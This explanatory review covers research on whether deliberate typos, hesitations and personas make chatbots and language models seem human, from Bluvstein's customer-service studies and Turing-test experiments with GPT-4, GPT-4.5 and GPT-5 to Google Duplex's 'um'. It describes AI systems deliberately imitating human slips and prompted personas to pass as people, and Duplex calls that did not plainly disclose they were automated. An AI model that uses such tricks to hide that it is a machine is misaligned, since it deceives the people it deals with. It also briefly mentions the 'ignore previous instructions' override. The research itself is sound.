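A typo raised perceived humanness more than three times as much when participants only looked at a greeting as it did in the live chats. In Study 1C, Bluvstein and colleagues asked 301 people to imagine contacting their phone company about a problem and showed them a screenshot of the agent's first messages. Perceived humanness was 2.73 if the messages had no typo and 5.15 if the agent had written "esle" and then corrected it to "else", a difference of 2.4 points.

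This is probably because a standard greeting gave participants almost nothing else to judge the sender by. In a live chat, participants also see whether the agent understands them, so the effect of one early typo may fade as the conversation goes on. However, none of the experiments measured how humanness changed during a chat.

A larger screenshot study compared the typo with other ways of making an agent seem human. Its 815 participants saw an agent with a photo of a person or a drawn avatar, with or without a name, and presented as a man or a woman.

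| Feature of the agent | Perceived humanness without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected typo | 2.44 | 4.08 |
| Photo of a person instead of an avatar | 3.18 | 3.36 |
| Name | 3.20 | 3.34 |

The photo had a small effect, the name's effect could be due to chance, and the agent's gender made no difference. Companies have given their chatbots names and faces for years, so customers have good reason to ignore them. Corrected typos may have worked so well because few companies had tried them.

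Most people wouldn't have predicted this. In the pilot survey, the researchers described an agent to 403 people and asked how much customers would want to work with it. Agents without typos scored 5.76 out of 7, and agents who made and corrected several typos scored 3.80. Participants who imagined themselves as managers were even more pessimistic about typos than those who imagined themselves as customers.

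Yet people who saw the screenshot with the corrected typo were more interested in dealing with the agent again than people who saw no typo (4.66 versus 3.72). They also expected more help from it and were slightly more willing to look into a special offer it might recommend. The pilot isn't an exact comparison, because it described "several" typos and the screenshot contained one. Still, people seem to be bad at predicting how they would react to a small, promptly corrected mistake.

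### When people know what they are talking to

In Study 3, Bluvstein and colleagues showed 386 participants a phone company's chat window in which the greeting from the agent, Angela, appeared one message at a time. They told some participants that Angela was a new AI chatbot, others that Angela was a new employee, and a third group only that the company was developing a chat platform.

| What participants knew | No typo | Corrected typo | Difference |
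|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the agent's identity | 3.14 | 4.97 | 1.83 |
| The agent was a chatbot | 2.53 | 3.25 | 0.72 |
| The agent was a human | 3.78 | 5.30 | 1.52 |

Telling people that the agent, Angela, was a chatbot reduced the effect of the typo by more than half. Some effect remained even though every participant in that group correctly remembered this.

More strangely, an employee whom participants knew to be human scored only 3.78 without a typo, lower than an unidentified agent who corrected one. This makes sense only if participants took "humanness" to mean something besides being biologically human. The questionnaire asked whether Angela would get a joke or ever got tired, and a stiff corporate greeting gives little sign of either. An employee who mistypes a word and corrects it may seem more like someone with a personality.

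Bluvstein and colleagues point out that companies could therefore use corrected typos while being open about using a chatbot, though it isn't obvious what they would gain. The known chatbot's score rose only to 3.25, still below the midpoint. The typo didn't make it seem warmer (4.68 with the typo, 4.60 without) or make participants more inclined to reward it. Across the three groups combined, the typo raised expected helpfulness from 4.10 to 4.59, but participants had only watched a greeting and had no problem for the chatbot to solve.

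Participants also rated agents that corrected a typo as more careless and error-prone than agents that made none (3.84 versus 2.21), regardless of what they knew about the agent. The correction made a good impression but did not cancel the bad one left by the typo. Which impression matters more probably depends on what the customer wants from the agent.

### Whether people share more personal information

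A chatbot that seems human might get people to reveal more about themselves, which would interest marketers and fraudsters. In an earlier abstract of their research, Bluvstein and colleagues said that corrected typos led people to reveal more. Their published paper drops the claim and describes the findings on personal information as inconsistent.

The best evidence for the claim comes from the chats with human research assistants. Afterwards, participants marked which of 18 kinds of private information, including medical records and tax documents, they would share with the same agent. They chose an average of 6.6 if the assistant had corrected typos and 4.4 if there had been none. The difference is large, but participants were only saying what they would share. During the chat, they answered an average of 7.6 of the eight personal questions when the assistant corrected typos and 7.3 when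 there were none, a difference that could be due to chance.

In Study 2, though, whether the scripted chatbot made or corrected typos had no statistically significant effect on how many questions people answered. It asked ten, such as the participant's date of birth and zip code, and people could skip any of them by pressing a button. They answered 7.8 on average when the chatbot corrected its typos, 7.4 when it made none and 7.9 when it left them uncorrected, even though uncorrected typos hadn't made it seem any more human. In Study 1A, people were willing to share slightly fewer items with the agent that corrected its typos. The large screenshot study found no overall effect.

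Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that two reactions cancel each other out. A corrected typo makes the agent seem more human, which encourages people to confide in it, but also more careless, which makes them reluctant to trust it with their data. The answers in Study 3 fit this explanation, since people were more willing to share when they rated the agent as more human and less willing when they rated it as more careless. But the experiment didn't vary carelessness separately from humanness, so it can't show that either impression affected people's willingness to share. A trusting person might both think well of the agent and share more with it.

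### Edits that people can watch

The corrections in these experiments arrived as separate messages. Zhou and Hu built a typing simulator that instead makes corrections while the user watches. In their pilot study, participants talked about their hobbies with three agents in turn. One replied quickly, another paused as it typed, and the third both paused and visibly edited its text. The researchers recruited 20 people but could analyse only 11, mainly because several hadn't finished all three chats.

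On a scale from 1 to 5, the self-editing agent averaged 2.91 for human-likeness, the fast one 2.46 and the hesitating one 1.73. With 11 participants, these differences could easily be due to chance. Zhou and Hu nevertheless count the self-editing agent's higher average as support for their hypothesis, which is too generous. Six participants liked the self-editing agent best, three the fast one and two the hesitating one.

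In their comments, some participants said the slower self-editing agent seemed to be considering its answers. One noticed that it corrected typos and rewrote earlier answers, suspected that it was trying to imitate a person, and found this somewhat "creepy". Another wanted the designers to hide the "intermediate output" of the language model. This participant had evidently taken the visible edits, which were meant to make the agent seem human, for the inner workings of a machine.

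The agent that only hesitated scored poorly, and participants found it "dumb" and "robotic", perhaps because a delay with no visible activity looks like a slow computer. But the three agents' replies also differed by accident. The software reset the language model before each reply, so the agents forgot what the user had told them and sometimes repeated themselves. Participants complained about this at length, especially with the hesitating agent. Its bad replies could therefore have lowered its score as much as the delays did.

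### Why the experiments disagree

The humanness scores come from different scales, so the usual way to compare them is to divide each difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings are spread. The result shows how large the effect is relative to ordinary disagreement between participants. In experiments of this kind, +1 is a very large increase and +0.2 is a small one.

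| Experiment | What participants knew about the partner | Uncorrected typos | Corrected typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live booking, plain version (Bührke and colleagues) | A chatbot | −0.31 | Not tested |
| Live booking, humanlike version (Bührke and colleagues) | A chatbot that said it was not human | −0.53 | Not tested |
| Live chat, Study 1A (Bluvstein and colleagues) | Not told | Not tested | +0.47 |
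| Live chat with real people, Study 1B | Could be either | Not tested | +0.47 |
| Live chat, Study 2 | Not told | +0.02 | +0.36 |
| Chat with buttons | Not told | +0.05 | +0.33 |
| Screenshot, Study 1C | Not told | Not tested | +1.45 |
| Screenshot with names and photos | Not told | Not tested | +1.07 |
| Greeting on screen, Study 3 | Not told | Not tested | +1.34 |
| Greeting on screen, Study 3 | A chatbot | Not tested | +0.60 |
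| Greeting on screen, Study 3 | A human | Not tested | +1.10 |

The uncorrected typos' effects of −0.31, +0.02 and +0.05 are all small enough to be chance.

The disagreement is partly explained by the fact that Bührke and colleagues' chatbot never corrected its typos. Two experiments with random assignment compared corrected and uncorrected errors directly, and in both, only the corrected errors raised perceived humanness. The finding that a corrected "helo" helps is therefore consistent with the finding that an uncorrected "Heloo" doesn't.

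This doesn't explain, however, why uncorrected typos did harm in the e-bike experiment but not in Study 2. The usual suggestion is that the e-bike participants knew they were booking through a chatbot. People who are unsure whether their partner is human might take a typo as a slight sign of both a person and carelessness, and the two effects could cancel out. Once they know it is a program, they would see only the carelessness. The complaints about the developers fit this explanation well.

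The data give weaker support to the idea that a typo's effect depends on whether people know they are talking to a chatbot. Bluvstein and colleagues found that a corrected typo still helped a chatbot that everyone knew to be a chatbot, so knowing doesn't make every typo harmful. Their Study 3 had no uncorrected typos, and Study 2 didn't vary what people knew. So nobody has shown that the same uncorrected typo does harm when people know the agent is a chatbot but not when they don't. Showing that would take a single experiment with flawless messages, uncorrected typos and corrected typos, each from an agent that participants believe to be a chatbot, believe to be a person or can't identify.

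Until someone runs that experiment, the differences between the questionnaires explain the conflicting results at least as well. The e-bike participants rated competence and conscientiousness as part of humanness, and typos should lower both. Bluvstein and colleagues asked about jokes and tiredness, and a typo might suggest a tired person. The two teams could therefore have reported opposite results even if their participants reacted the same way. When Bluvstein and colleagues reanalyzed their data using only the question of how human the agent seemed, corrected typos still helped. A similar check of the e-bike data would be easy and might settle much of the dispute.

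The tasks also differed. Someone booking a bike needs the chatbot to get the date, place and email address right, and a misspelled city is alarming. Angela mostly asked personal questions or said hello, so a typo had no consequences.

The number of errors may have mattered as well. Angela made one or two, while the e-bike chatbot kept making them. In *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*, readers' trust fell by a similar amount with each misspelled word, such as "pisitive" or "theere", added to a short passage. The passages weren't chats, and the study measured trust rather than how human the writer seemed, but the finding makes it risky to treat all chats with typos as a single condition.

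The effect of language is harder to assess. The e-bike chats were in German, which capitalizes every noun, and the version with errors also wrote the names of cities in lower case. German speakers may be more or less tolerant of such errors in a chat than English speakers are, but no study has tried the same typos in both languages.

Timing may not explain why Study 1A by Bluvstein and colleagues disagrees with the e-bike experiment. Study 1A was published in 2024 and the e-bike experiment in 2021, but Study 1A's COVID-19 cover story suggests that it was run during the pandemic, so the two may be about the same age. Attitudes to typos may have changed since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, as Ellison suggested in comments that Hindi reported. If both experiments came before that change, it couldn't explain their disagreement, though it could make both results out of date.

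### Newer studies and current models

No one seems to have published a replication of the corrected-typo experiments with a current language model. This is a serious gap, because Angela was a script that recognized keywords. A fluent model gives people much more evidence to judge by, so a typo might matter less. But flawless fluency has also become a reason to suspect a machine, so a typo might now matter more. The older experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

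In *Artificial Normality*, Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the e-bike study, argue that a minor error seems normal when a chatbot seems human, so users are less likely to look for its cause and they stay more satisfied. Two experiments generally supported this. The summary of an Indiana University project, *Tolerance for Error in Human-Like AI*, similarly describes people as more forgiving when humanlike AI mistypes or mishears something, but suggests they also feel freer to take out their frustration on the AI.

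Bluvstein and colleagues asked whether an error makes a chatbot seem human, whereas Brendel and colleagues asked whether seeming human protects a chatbot from the consequences of an error. Both effects could exist. However, the earlier e-bike experiment showed no sign of such protection. Ratings of the service fell by 0.39 points for Laura and by 0.21 for the plain version, and neither fall was statistically significant. The newer theory also covers minor errors in general, and people may react differently to a chatbot that misunderstands a request than to one that types "Heloo".

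*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) is the closest recent experiment on humanlike style, and was run in several countries. The researchers prompted a language model to vary its response speed and reply length, use colloquialisms and emojis, and go by the name Alex or a local equivalent. In a separate variation, they made the model more sociable, for example by having it ask follow-up questions. People attributed more human qualities to the AI when its design was more humanlike, but the effects on engagement and trust differed across countries. Typos weren't among the listed changes, and the model's speed, tone and name changed together, so their separate effects can't be determined from the results.

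## Live imitation tests, from Turing's proposal to language models

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed both the imitation test and the idea that a machine taking it should make mistakes on purpose. He was answering the claim that an interrogator could expose a machine by setting it sums, because it would never get one wrong. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the test would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

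A sample conversation earlier in the paper contains a mistake that would serve this purpose well. The interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 to 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but a person would get this result by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds, so it looks more human than a random wrong digit would. The pause also seems human, since a computer could answer at once.

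A deliberately wrong sum hides an ability that most people lack, whereas a typo makes it look as if someone is typing. The people who first entered programs in imitation contests put a lot of work into imitating human typing.

### Typing tricks in the Loebner Prize

Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist won the first Loebner Prize contest in 1991. In a 1992 article titled "Artificial stupidity", The Economist attributed the victory partly to the program's ability to imitate human typing errors. The term "artificial stupidity" has since come to mean making a program perform worse than it could, for instance so that people will mistake it for a human or have a chance of beating it at a game.

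PC Therapist was a descendant of ELIZA, the first chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (Pereira, Coheur and colleagues, 2016) explains that ELIZA compared each message with a list of patterns and rearranged the words. If a user wrote "You are very patient", it could answer, "What makes you think I am very patient?" If nothing matched, it gave a stock reply such as "Please go on." A program this simple has little chance of seeming human through its knowledge, so its maker has a good reason to work on how it types.

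Until 2017, the contest's judges saw each message appear one character at a time, so every program had to type at some speed and in some rhythm. Michael Mauldin's program Julia simulated typing, with pauses between characters modelled on records of a real person typing. Philip Maymin's 1995 entry typed slowly, which looks human and also uses up the judge's time, leaving fewer questions for the program to get wrong. Jason Hutchens, whose program HeX won in 1996, published a paper the next year called *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*. Once the organisers switched to showing whole messages, typing rhythm no longer mattered.

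These stories show what the programmers believed would work, but they are poor evidence that it did, because the judges compared whole programs and nobody entered the same program with and without typing errors. Lortie and Guitton found no benefit from typing errors in their analysis of Loebner conversations. No program ever won the contest's larger prizes, which required a program to be indistinguishable from a person. Elbot, the 2008 winner, deceived three of its twelve judges.

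Some judges also mistook people for computers. In the 1991 contest, three of them made this error about Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare. One explained that no person would know so much about the subject. Turing had expected interrogators to think like this, and a wrong answer or two might have helped Clay seem human.

### Characters with an excuse for their mistakes

Another way to make errors look human is to invent a character likely to make them. Kenneth Colby's PARRY, from 1971, simulated a paranoid patient. Its tricks, according to Pereira and colleagues, included admitting ignorance, changing the subject and bringing up the Mafia. A program can use these when it can't interpret a question, and they fit a suspicious, distracted patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients could not tell the two apart.

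Eugene Goostman, a chatbot by Vladimir Veselov and his team, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. The boy's age excused gaps in his knowledge, and English being a foreign language to him excused bad grammar. At a 2014 event organised by the University of Reading, the chatbot convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, and the organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test.

The announcement relied on a prediction in Turing's paper that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. The organisers therefore treated deceiving 30% of interrogators as a pass. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) follow the philosopher Jack Copeland in rejecting this threshold. On Copeland's reading, Turing was forecasting progress, and his standard for passing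 was a comparison with a party game in which a man pretends to be a woman. By that standard, a machine passes if interrogators are no better at spotting it than they are at spotting the man.

Goostman's persona also made the test easier in a way that a pass rate doesn't show. A judge who reads a garbled sentence from a supposed adult native speaker may reasonably suspect a bad program. But the judge would expect the same sentence from a child writing in a foreign language, so the mistakes are very little evidence of a program, however many it makes. Temtsin and colleagues see a strong resemblance between Goostman and the young, careless persona that Jones and Bergen later gave to GPT-4.

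### *Human or Not*

Language models brought much larger tests. In *Human or Not* (2023), a game with more than 1.5 million players, each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. Jones and Bergen (2023) report in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that these players were right 68% of the time, recognising 73% of humans and 60% of bots. The false positive rate, the share of humans mistaken for bots, was therefore 27%.

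AI21 Labs, the company that ran the game, reported that players tended to assume bots wouldn't make typos or use slang, although most of its bots did both. The game doesn't show how much the typos helped, because the bots also had invented personalities and backstories and deliberately delayed their replies.

The design also makes the percentages hard to interpret. Each turn lasted at most 20 seconds, which ruled out complicated questions. Players had no fixed roles as interrogator or witness, and *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) notes that some pretended to be bots instead of trying to seem human. A person doing that might well write flawless, formal sentences, which would make good spelling look like a better sign of a machine than it is.

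### Telling GPT-4 to make more mistakes

Only Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, among these experiments, varied how many errors a language model had to make while keeping the rest of its instructions nearly the same. It was a two-party test on a public website with a five-minute limit. They wrote many prompts for GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, and recruited players through social media. They analysed 4,730 games, 793 of them with human witnesses.

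With the best prompt, GPT-4 convinced interrogators that it was human in 49.7% of its games. Human witnesses were judged human in 66% of theirs, ELIZA in 22% and the best version of GPT-3.5 in 20%. GPT-4's success depended heavily on the prompt, and its rate fell to 6% with the worst one.

For three of the prompts, Jones and Bergen compared two levels of spelling and grammar errors:

| Prompt | Errors requested | Judged human | Games |
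|---|---|---|---|
| Sardonic persona | None | 20% | 90 |
| Sardonic persona | Few | 24% | 90 |
| Casual young persona, first version | Some | 12% | 16 |
| Casual young persona, first version | Many | 39% | 90 |
| Casual young persona, second version | Few | 35% | 57 |
| Casual young persona, second version | Some | 50% | 854 |

In each pair, the version with more errors did better, and Jones and Bergen conclude that asking for more errors generally helped. The evidence is thin, because five of the six versions played only 16 to 90 games. The difference between 20% and 24% is about four games out of 90, which could easily be luck, and the 12% is two successes in 16 games.

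The way the website chose its prompts further weakens the comparison. Before each game against a machine, the software drew a random score for every available version, based on that version's wins and losses so far and on how confident the interrogators had been. It then used the version with the highest score. Versions that had done well usually drew high scores, so they got more games.

This is a sensible way to search for a good prompt, but it can exaggerate the differences between prompts. Suppose two versions are equally convincing, but one loses its first few games through bad luck. The software will then seldom choose it, so its record has little chance to recover. The other wins early, plays hundreds of games and settles near its true success rate. The table then shows a gap between two equally good prompts. The version with 16 games and a 12% success rate may be an example. Jones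 and Bergen warn that the lowest scores rest on the fewest games. They also released the prompts in batches and improved the delay and other features along the way, so some versions may have run on better software.

Even at face value, the table doesn't show that more errors are always better. The second version of the casual young persona was a light edit of the first, with instructions to be less informal and make some errors instead of many. Its success rate was 50%, compared with 39% for the first. The two prompts with instructions to make "some" errors had success rates of 12% and 50%, so the rest of the prompt clearly mattered a great deal. So did temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 in the best prompt went with a fall in the success rate from 50% to 30%, a bigger difference than any linked to errors in the same prompt.

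The best prompt described a cheeky young person who mostly writes in lower case, seldom uses punctuation and often gets words wrong, partly from typing fast and partly from poor spelling. The model could therefore produce typos, misspellings or both. The prompt also instructed it not to overdo the slang and errors, especially at the beginning of a chat. This was probably wise, since interrogators who correctly identified a machine sometimes said that its mistakes were unconvincing, for example because there were too many. At other times they said that its spelling and grammar were too perfect.

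Players also cited spelling and grammar errors as reasons for judging a witness human, both when the witness was human and when it was a machine. Slang and abbreviations fooled them more reliably. Players often cited an informal tone when they mistook a machine for a human, but rarely when they correctly identified a human. The reverse was true of a plausible life story. They mentioned slow replies about equally often for humans and machines, which suggests that the artificial delay was about right.

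### A cleaner test with the same persona

People could play the 2023 game as often as they liked, so some learned from experience and some met one machine after another. For their 2024 test, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 paid participants, randomly assigned them to roles and witnesses, and let each play once. They adapted the public game's best prompt, with its occasional spelling errors.

Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real humans in 67%. GPT-4's rate was statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected from random guessing. Yet the interrogators who judged GPT-4 to be human were 73% confident on average, so they evidently didn't think they were guessing.

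This was a much better test of whether GPT-4 could pass, but a worse one of whether typos helped, because every language model had the same prompt and no version had clean spelling. The only evidence about typos comes from the reasons interrogators gave for their decisions. About 43% of those reasons concerned spelling, grammar, capitalisation, tone or other features of style. Spelling and grammar errors, an informal tone and plausible answers were among the most common reasons for deciding that a witness was human. But some interrogators decided that a witness was a machine because it was too informal or seemed to be forcing a persona, and these were also among the most common reasons for that decision.

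People aren't always right about why they made a decision. An interrogator who was already inclined to trust a witness because of a joke might cite a typo because it is easier to describe. The reasons interrogators give show that they regard typos as evidence of a person, but not how many verdicts would have changed without the typos.

### GPT-4.5 passes without a request for misspellings

In earlier three-party tests, where an interrogator questions a person and a machine side by side, interrogators correctly identified language models as the machine more than 90% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) was the first paper to report models passing this kind of test. The full results, published in the journal PNAS in May 2026, cover 1,023 five-minute games played by psychology students in San Diego and paid workers from the recruitment site Prolific.

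| Machine | Chosen as the human with a persona prompt | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the human in nearly three out of four games. Llama, an openly available model from Meta, was about as convincing as the people it competed with. Students were harder to fool than Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life, but they still chose GPT-4.5 in 69% of games.

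The models without a persona were still told that they were taking part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and their prompt included recent news and details of the game. Under these conditions, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program. Jones and Bergen infer that even very capable models can't easily work out for themselves which behavior will look human. Jones told UC San Diego that it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". It had been harder in 2023, when only one of dozens of combinations of model, prompt and settings reached 50%.

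The persona prompt that Jones and Bergen published describes an introverted young person who knows internet culture, and it includes instructions to write very short replies, use slang, and leave out full stops and apostrophes. Chatbots in the earlier tests added typos, but this prompt doesn't mention typos or misspellings. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts on seven models.

The 73% is therefore not a success rate for deliberate typos. A model can beat real people in a direct comparison without being told to misspell words. Readers may still see errors in its writing, because leaving out apostrophes turns "don't" into "dont", which some people would call a typo. The model may also have made a few typos without being asked, since young people who write like this online tend to make them. The researchers have released the transcripts, so anyone could count the typos.

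The persona also changed the length of the replies, the vocabulary, the apparent age of the witness and its attitude to the conversation, so the gap between 73% and 36% doesn't isolate the effect of missing punctuation. Short replies alone could account for much of the gap, since they give an interrogator less to find fault with and don't sound like an assistant trying to be helpful. Jones and Bergen call for more rigorous research into which features of a prompt matter.

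None of these tests is much use for judging corrected typos. The one-message rule kept witnesses from sending "*help" straight after "helo", and interrogators never saw anyone typing. If typos helped in these games, they were uncorrected ones, which made no difference in Bluvstein and colleagues' experiments. Both findings could hold because someone chatting about life goals may hardly notice a slip, while an interrogator is looking for anything that could show whether the witness is human.

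### Which reasons led to the right answer

In the three-party games, 27% of the interrogators' reasons concerned the witness's use of language, such as "They had a typo." Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Many people reported only a feeling they couldn't explain.

Interrogators were most often right when they based their verdict on how directly a witness handled questions, or on something the witness didn't know. These reasons had little to do with spelling. One interrogator correctly reasoned that a witness who lacked a piece of knowledge "any AI should know" was the human. Turing's wrong sum would have been a good defence against this interrogator. Ignorance is harder for a machine to fake than a typo, because the machine has to keep track of what its character would know. To make GPT-4 feign ignorance, the 2023 and 2024 prompts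 described it as bad at maths and not very knowledgeable.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asked about feelings, opinions, humor or experiences in 50%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about human experiences and the weather were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily write about love or the wind on one's face because people have written so much about these subjects.

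Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, a common way of trying to break a language model out of its role. Few tried this, and those who did may have been better interrogators in general, so the tactic may not explain their accuracy. It has an advantage over checking for typos, because the interrogator decides when to use it and what to ask. An interrogator looking for typos has to wait for the witness to make one, and the machine's designer can decide whether it will.

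### Fifteen minutes, and no time limit at all

A machine that passes as human for eight short messages in a five-minute test might be detected after twenty, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with a 15-minute limit and didn't let interrogators finish early. The 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 in the meantime, so the new test used GPT-5 with the same persona.

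Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the real person in 89 of 150 games, or 59%. Llama won 56% of its games and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's lead over the humans was of borderline statistical significance, but interrogators clearly could not reliably tell the two apart. Their accuracy did not vary with the number of messages in a game.

GPT-5's 59% is lower than the 76% that GPT-4.5 scored with Prolific workers in five minutes. The extra time may have helped the interrogators, GPT-5 may have played the persona less well, or people may have become more suspicious between the two experiments. The replication doesn't show which of these explains the difference, because it had no five-minute games with GPT-5 and no version without the persona. GPT-5's result is also weak evidence of how newer models would do. GPT-4o did poorly without a persona, which suggests that a more capable model won't automatically seem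 more human.

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result when they let interrogators at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand question a person and GPT-4-Turbo for as long as they wanted. Of the 37 interrogators, 36 identified the machine. In the researchers' version of the party game, only 16 of 37 identified the man who was pretending to be a woman. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed badly by Turing's standard, as Copeland reads it.

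It did so even though its prompt told it to make frequent grammatical errors and skip unnecessary punctuation. This is the clearest evidence from these tests that asking a model for mistakes isn't enough to make it pass as human. Temtsin and colleagues didn't test a version without them, so the result doesn't show that the mistakes did harm.

Temtsin and colleagues attribute the machines' better results in other tests to the five-minute limit. Their own interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to decide which player was the machine, so a shorter limit would have cut many of them off. But they also found that the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. Given this finding and the 15-minute replication, time is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

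The prompt is a better candidate. It asked GPT-4-Turbo for formal language, frequent errors and answers of up to two sentences. Few people write formally while making constant grammatical mistakes, except perhaps in a foreign language, and the prompt said that the character knew only English. In the other tests, the casual persona made its missing punctuation believable. The Canterbury prompt also told the model to wait before answering, as if it were thinking and typing. A language model can't do this unless other software delays its message, so if the replies arrived at full speed, their timing could have exposed it regardless of the spelling.

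The interrogators may also have affected the result, since they came to a laboratory, practised with the chat program beforehand and questioned someone from their own university. The San Diego students, who also shared a campus with their human witnesses, correctly chose the human over GPT-4o without a persona in 83% of games. By comparison, 97% is high but not extraordinary. The Canterbury result mostly shows how a language model performs when it plays an unconvincing character.

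### A prompt that asked for self-corrections

The experiment by Rahimov and colleagues is the closest of these tests to the corrected typos in the chatbot studies, because their prompt included self-corrections. They told a model to use occasional typos, corrections and informal punctuation, along with hesitation, changes of mind, slang, emojis and personal stories. They compared it with the same model without these instructions, in a two-minute chat with one partner and in a five-minute test with a human and a machine side by side.

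| Test | Interrogators who identified the AI without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One partner, two minutes | 28 of 41 (68%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Human and machine, five minutes | 27 of 29 (93%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

The prompt made the machine harder to spot by more than 20 percentage points in both formats. The groups were small, but the two results agree, and a difference this large would be fairly unusual by chance in either one. As with Jones and Bergen's persona, we can't tell which instruction was responsible. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, is also tiny by current standards, so it may not have corrected itself convincingly, or at all, even though the prompt asked it to do so now and then.

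With the prompt, the machine still lost 71% of the direct comparisons. Rahimov and colleagues attribute the better detection in these games to their stricter design, which offered both the interrogator and the human witness a bonus if the interrogator answered correctly. The model's weakness surely contributed too. In the single-partner chats, the partner was always a machine, so there is no way to tell whether the 56% who were fooled were responding to the prompt's humanlike touches or would have called almost anyone human after two minutes.

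### Whether these are cheap tricks

Jones and Bergen accept that GPT-4.5 may have passed partly because it wrote short, sloppy messages, which interrogators associated with people. Interrogators did pay a lot of attention to style. But Jones and Bergen argue that style can't be the whole explanation, because a machine wins a three-party game only by seeming more human than a real person. They conclude that superficial tricks alone aren't enough to win, although a superficial flaw can make a model lose.

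Having the machine compete against a real person protects the test from a trick only if people use the trick too, or if interrogators also look at something else. If interrogators always chose whichever witness made a typo, and the machine always made one but only 20% of people did, the machine would win 90% of its games with this trick alone. It would win the 80% of games in which only it made a typo, and half of the other 20%, in which both witnesses made one and the interrogator had to guess.

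Nearly three quarters of the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts had nothing to do with linguistic style, and a witness with perfect slang still had to answer questions about its job, its opinions and its day. GPT-4.5 was judged human 73% of the time, against 56% for Llama with the same persona, so the instructions alone didn't produce the result. Some of that difference could come from GPT-4.5 being better at the style, but writing consistently in character through an unpredictable conversation is more than a simple trick. The persona seems to have been necessary for these models to pass, but far from sufficient.

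Rahimov and colleagues argue that a perfect imitation of a person should be chosen half the time, so a machine's score above 50% shows that something was wrong with the experiment. But interrogators compare a witness with their own idea of how people write, and a machine can fit that idea better than a particular person does. A chatty person would likewise be chosen more often than a stiff one.

GPT-4.5 had instructions to be brief, use slang and drop its apostrophes, but the human witnesses did not. A middle-aged Prolific worker who punctuated carefully may have looked more like a machine than GPT-4.5 did. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as the model if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Giving the persona prompt to half of the human witnesses would show how much of GPT-4.5's advantage came from the persona.

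## Imitated slips in deployed systems, and the rules on disclosure

Duplex, a Google program that makes phone calls, called a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of the calls at a company conference in May 2018. Unlike people who join an imitation test, the staff had not been warned that they might be talking to a machine. Duplex said "um" like someone thinking, and Fortune (2018) reported that the people who answered didn't seem to realise the caller was software.

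### The "um" in Google's phone calls

People objected to Duplex's "um" for the same reason that they might object to a scripted "helo", although an "um" is a spoken hesitation rather than a typo. In *Google Duplex*, the company's announcement, Leviathan and Matias (2018) gave practical reasons for using it. They wrote that stilted computer voices are frustrating to talk to, and that an "um" could smooth the join between pieces of synthesized speech and let the listener know that Duplex was still working on its answer. They reported that conversations with these hesitations sounded more familiar and natural in their user studies, but gave no figures.

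Fillers do signal a delay. In *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (2002), Herbert Clark and Jean Fox Tree found that English speakers tend to say "uh" before a short delay and "um" before a longer one. A listener who hears "um" therefore knows that the line hasn't gone dead and an answer is coming.

Critics thought the hesitations were meant mainly to deceive. Fortune quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called it horrifying that Google had added "ummm" and "aaah" to fool the person on the other end while the audience cheered. Speech Technology's *Google's Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice* reported that others called the hesitations "deception by design".

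Google promised within days to build in disclosure, but it didn't explain how this would work when BuzzFeed News asked (*Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*). The company was more specific in June. According to *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018), Duplex would introduce itself as an automated assistant, tell people that it was recording the call, and have human operators on standby. But when VentureBeat later recorded a real call to a restaurant, Duplex said only that it was calling from Google and that the call might be recorded, so the person who answered could easily have taken it for a Google employee.

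Duplex is a well-documented case of an imitated slip, but nobody seems to have measured the slip's effect. Google didn't publish a comparison of calls with and without "um". The bookings were genuine, so the only obvious loss to the staff was the chance to know who was calling.

### Chatbots that pretend to type

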